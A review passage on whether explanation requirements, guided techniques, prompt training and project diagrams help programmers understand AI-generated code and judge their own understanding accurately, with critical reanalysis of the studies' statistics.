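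## Explanation requirements and other ways to correct self-assessment

Making programmers explain AI-written code could improve their understanding, lower their confidence, or make their confidence more accurate, and any of these can happen without the others. In this invented example, four programmers each predict how many of 12 questions about their code they will answer correctly. Each cell gives the prediction, then the actual score.

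| Programmer | No intervention | Lower confidence | More understanding | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 4 | 7, 4 | 10, 7 | 8, 4 |
| B | 8, 6 | 5, 6 | 8, 9 | 9, 6 |
| C | 11, 7 | 8, 7 | 11, 10 | 10, 7 |
| D | 9, 9 | 6, 9 | 9, 12 | 11, 9 |
| Bias | +3 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| Correlation | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.99 |

If everyone predicts three fewer correct answers, the group is no longer overconfident on average, but the predictions rank people no more accurately. A, who understands the least, still predicts a higher score than D does, though D understands the most and now underrates herself. Teaching everyone enough to answer three more questions correctly removes the bias just as well and is more useful, but the predictions still rank people badly. If the predictions ranked people better but were just as high on average, the group would be as overconfident as before, but a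 teacher could use the predictions to decide whom to help.

### Seven ways to make students work for the code

Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, compared students' confidence with their later performance. They designed seven techniques that make novices think about AI-generated code before they can use it:

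| Technique | What the student has to do |
|---|---|
| Guided-Write-Over | Type over each line of the code while reading explanations of its parts |
| Solve-Code-Puzzle | Put scrambled lines into the right order and indentation |
| Verify-and-Review | Find and fix three or four errors that the AI has added |
| Interactive-Pseudo-Code | Turn a plain-language outline into code |
| Explain-before-Usage | Answer three to five questions about parts of the code |
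| Lead-and-Reveal | Say what each step should do before seeing the code for it |
| Trace-and-Predict | Step through the running code and predict the values it produces |

In a baseline condition, students saw the code with an explanation and could use it immediately.

In the first experiment, 82 students from a university data structures course each did four tasks using one technique or the baseline, then two similar tasks without AI. The baseline group averaged 31.5%, compared with 58.3% for Lead-and-Reveal and 54.1% for both Solve-Code-Puzzle and Trace-and-Predict. With only 10 or 11 students per group, none of these differences from the baseline was statistically significant.

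Explain-before-Usage is the closest of the seven techniques to a plain explanation requirement. Several students said it made them think more deeply, but one said it taught them "just little bits" of the code. The researchers added its questions to Trace-and-Predict, then tested that technique and Lead-and-Reveal in a second experiment.

### Lead-and-Reveal step by step

The improved version of Lead-and-Reveal works like this:

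1. The student asks a chatbot for code to solve a task. The tool has the solution but keeps it hidden.
2. A language model breaks the solution into goals and lines, and writes a question about the next step, with some context.
3. The student describes in their own words what that step should do.
4. A language model checks the description and gives a hint or points out a missing detail. After a third failed attempt, the tool shows the answer.
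5. The line of code for that step appears, and the student can hover over it for an explanation.
6. The student moves on to the next step, and can use the code once every line is visible.

For the online shop's discount function, the tool might explain that customers can type in any percentage and ask what the function should do before calculating the price. If the student answered that it should keep the percentage between 0 and 100, the tool would show the line that does this.

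The second experiment had 42 students from the same kind of course. Each student used Lead-and-Reveal, Trace-and-Predict and the baseline, each for a different topic. After each topic, they rated from 1 to 5 their confidence that they could write, modify or extend similar code without AI. Later they did two tasks per topic without AI, filling in important lines the researchers had removed from a program.

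| | Baseline | Lead-and-Reveal | Trace-and-Predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between confidence and score | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Average score without AI | 57.6% | 55.0% | 64.3% |
| Average time with the technique | 8 min | 14 min | 21 min |
| Average workload rating, out of 100 | 58.9 | 59.6 | 67.1 |

Kazemitabaar and colleagues concluded that Lead-and-Reveal brought students' perceived ability closer to their actual ability, because only its correlation was statistically significant (p = 0.017). As with the two correlations in the Aporia study, this difference in significance does not show that the techniques differ. Even if every score were independent, the correlations of 0.26 and 0.16 would differ by only about 0.7 standard errors (p ≈ 0.5, calculated here).

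The evidence is weaker still because the published p-values are consistent with a sample size of 84 scores, two per student, rather than 42 students. Each student's two scores are paired with the same confidence rating, so they aren't independent. With 42 students, a correlation of 0.26 would have a p-value of about 0.10, although averaging each student's two scores might raise the correlation a little.

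The correlation of 0.26 is also low. It was roughly 0.58 in the website experiment, where nobody had to explain anything, but the students and tests were too different for a direct comparison. The paper doesn't report bias, so we can't tell whether Lead-and-Reveal made students less overconfident. Students also didn't score better with it than with the baseline. The second experiment therefore suggests, at most, a small gain in ranking accuracy.

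Lead-and-Reveal may help people judge themselves because its questions were hard. Students earned an average of 58% on them, with half credit for a correct second attempt, compared with 76% for Trace-and-Predict. The questions also gave students practice in deciding what a program should do next, which is close to what the later test required. A student who kept getting this wrong had a good reason to lower her rating.

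### The Explanation Gate

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested an "Explanation Gate" that stopped novices from using AI-written code until they had explained it. The paper describes the participants as 53 undergraduates recruited through Prolific and 25 recent coding bootcamp graduates recruited through UserInterviews.com. The experiment didn't measure self-assessment, so it provides evidence only about the participants' actual understanding.

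The 78 participants knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a popular tool for building web pages. They had 90 minutes to build a course scheduler that let students enrol and warned them about overlapping classes. Each of the three randomly assigned groups had 26 people:

- The group without AI could use only React's official documentation.
- The group with unrestricted AI had Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their code editor and could add its code to their program with one click.
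- The Explanation Gate group had the same editor and model, but had to explain each piece of code before adding it.

The gate opened a box where the user had to explain the "causal logic" of the code and how it handled state updates (changes to the data the page keeps track of). A different model, GPT-4o, graded the answer from 1 to 5. Unlocking the code required at least a 3, which meant explaining how the parts work together. Saying that the code adds a button would get a 1. Anyone who scored below 3 got a hint and had to try again.

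After the building phase, the experimenter switched off the AI for everyone and put a bug into each program. When a student enrolled in a course, the page now showed the course as added without waiting for the database to confirm. If saving failed, the course disappeared the next time the student refreshed the page. Participants had 30 minutes to find and fix the bug.

| | No AI | Unrestricted AI | Explanation Gate |
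|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on automated checks | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Average building time | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
| Fixed the bug without AI | 18 of 26 (69%) | 6 of 26 (23%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |

The two AI groups produced programs of nearly equal quality, but the Explanation Gate group was much better at repairing them. The difference was 38 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 14 to 63 (calculated here). The paper reports an overall test statistic of 13.8 when it should be 12.7 for these counts, but this does not change the conclusion.

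The gate gave people practice on the thing that later broke, so the experiment doesn't show that explaining code helps with every kind of repair. The gate's standard question was about state updates. One of the paper's examples of a passing answer is that the keyword `await` makes the program wait for the database before updating the page. The experimenter created the bug partly by deleting that keyword. The advantage might have been smaller for a bug in the code that compares class times.

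The Explanation Gate group also spent about 16 minutes longer building their programs. Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that slowing people down might have helped even without the explanations. Adding a group that had to wait or reread the code for the same amount of time would test this.

In the unrestricted group, the six people who fixed the bug had asked the AI for explanations an average of 4.2 times, compared with 0.4 for those who failed. As in Shen and Tamkin's Trio experiment, participants chose how to use the AI, so the more capable ones may simply have asked more questions.

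Sankaranarayanan also calculates "epistemic debt" by subtracting the percentage of people in a group who fixed the bug from the group's average score for its programs. The result is 69.3 points with unrestricted AI and 27.6 with the gate. Neither the percentage nor the score measures confidence, so the difference between them is not a calibration gap. Participants with unrestricted AI might have known that they couldn't repair their programs.

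One comment suggests that the gate can correct a self-assessment. A participant who had planned to accept the code and move on said the box made them realise "I didn't actually know why the state was updating". The experimenter could have found out how often this happened by asking everyone, before the repair task, how likely they were to succeed.

### When confidence rose and became more accurate

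The clearest improvement in self-assessment comes from a study of students' ability to use AI to learn, which didn't test whether they understood their own code. In *Improving Student-AI Interaction Through Pedagogical Prompting* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025), 22 students who had recently finished their first programming course learned to write prompts that make a chatbot act as a tutor.

The students first wrote prompts for three fictional classmates who were stuck on programming problems. Graders looked for six elements, including the classmate's level, the exact difficulty, a teaching method and an instruction not to give away the solution. The students then spent 30 to 40 minutes building prompts piece by piece with automated feedback, and afterward wrote prompts for three similar problems.

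| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in using AI to learn, out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.63 |
| Correlation between confidence and prompting score | −0.15 | 0.54 |

Before the training, more confident students did not write better prompts. Afterward they did, and the group as a whole had become more confident. Some of the added confidence was probably justified, because prompting scores had risen on all six elements. Self-assessment can therefore improve without confidence falling.

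Chance alone is unlikely to explain the change in the correlation (p ≈ 0.02 in a rough test, calculated here, that treats the two sets of results as separate groups). However, the published p-value for the second correlation is 0.032, and with 22 people it would be about 0.01. Some data may have been missing, or the figure may be a mistake. The study also had no comparison group, so taking the first test may have contributed to the change.

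The training may have taught students what the graders wanted as well as how to judge themselves. In their first prompts, for example, no students told the AI what role to play, which was one of the six elements. A student who learned a lot from ChatGPT without doing this could reasonably have rated herself highly and still received a low score. After the training, she would have shared the graders' definition of a good prompt.

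Programmers might rate their understanding of code more accurately if someone first told them whether "understanding" meant knowing what the code does, explaining how it works or being able to repair it. In Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's experiment, a more specific question reduced the later fall in ratings. Clarifying the question would also take much less time than making people explain every change.

### When to ask, and what it costs

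| Method | When people have to think | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt training | Before a coding session | 30 to 40 minutes, once |
| Lead-and-Reveal | Before each line appears | About 6 minutes per topic |
| Trace-and-Predict | After the code appears, before using it | About 13 minutes per topic |
| Explanation Gate | Before each piece of code enters the program | About 16 minutes in a session that otherwise took 48 |

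Questions asked before the code is written, like the design questions in Kasibatla and colleagues' Aporia, let people notice a missing decision while it is still easy to fix. But good answers show only that a programmer knows what the code should do. Questions asked afterward, like the survey in the same study, can be about the actual code, though by then the programmer may have built several other features on top of it.

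The Explanation Gate acts between these points, when someone is about to accept the AI's work. Some evidence supports intervening at this moment. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports two studies. In the first, confidence followed accuracy less closely among people who had asked an AI for advice. In the second, exposure to AI advice had no such effect. The article suggests that the problem comes from deciding to rely on the advice rather than from seeing it.

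How much people lose by being interrupted depends on what they would otherwise have done with the time. The Explanation Gate group still finished faster than the group without AI, but about 72% of its members initially described the gate as annoying or an obstacle. In the second experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 15 of the 42 students were reluctant to use Trace-and-Predict, which took more than two and a half times as long as the baseline.

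### Rote answers and AI-written explanations

People can give an explanation without understanding the code. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, participants needed an average of 2.4 attempts to pass each gate. In 62% of the rejected attempts, they repeated the AI's prompt or the names in the code without explaining how anything worked. Most passed after one round of feedback. The feedback may have made them think, or it may have told them which words were missing.

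A longer answer isn't necessarily better evidence of understanding. Qiao and colleagues distinguish a coherent account of how someone did the work from a correct explanation of the finished code. A programmer could truthfully describe her prompts and tests and the errors she fixed without knowing what the finished code does when given a 150% discount.

She could also ask an AI tool to write the explanation. Participants in the Explanation Gate group had Claude open beside their code, and a model that grades text cannot detect who wrote a good answer. *ExplainRoute* (2026), which proposes a way to check programming tutors before release, summarises research showing that people learn by putting an explanation into words, not merely by reading a correct one. Pasting in Claude's answer would get her through the gate without doing this. If the answer was poor, reading it could also leave her more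 confident and less accurate, as happened in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*.

A short test without AI is harder to get around. For example, the programmer could predict what her code will do with an unusual input, then run it and compare. Unlike approval from an automated grader, this also gives her direct evidence about her judgment.

### Professional developers

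No 2026 trial appears to have tested an explanation requirement among professional developers. Latif and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that no study had traced which practices prevent the loss of understanding outside the classroom. Some commercial AI tools have offered learning modes since mid-2025, but according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), nobody has evaluated whether these modes close the gap in comprehension.

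Companies and open-source projects have introduced their own rules. The review describes a 90-day programme at Amazon that required two people to review changes to about 335 critical systems. The Linux kernel project requires contributors to label AI-assisted work and doesn't let AI agents sign for it. Such rules make someone responsible for the code, but they don't show whether that person understands it as well as they think. Practitioners in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) recommended earlier checks, human accountability and summaries of what generated changes do. Some teams instead gave code they couldn't understand back to an agent to repair.

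The closest randomised trial tested a diagram of the program instead of an explanation requirement. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) had 16 developers aged 20 to 30 use a coding agent to make three changes to an existing Python project. Eight also had a diagram of the project's main functions and the connections between them, which was updated as the agent worked.

Afterward, the developers answered questions about the project, rated their confidence in each answer and rated their overall understanding. They could look at the project but couldn't ask the agent for help.

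| Median result | With the map | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the features they had built, out of 16 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Confidence in each answer, out of 10 | 5.4 | 4.9 |

Neither understanding nor confidence differed clearly between the groups. Developers with the map did somewhat better on questions about how parts of the project were connected and somewhat worse at locating specific code, but with eight people per group, both differences could be due to chance. The similar averages don't show whether the map helped individuals judge their own understanding. That would require comparing how closely confidence followed correctness in each group, which the answer-by-answer ratings make possible.

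All eight developers who had the map still admitted accepting at least some of the agent's changes without really checking them.
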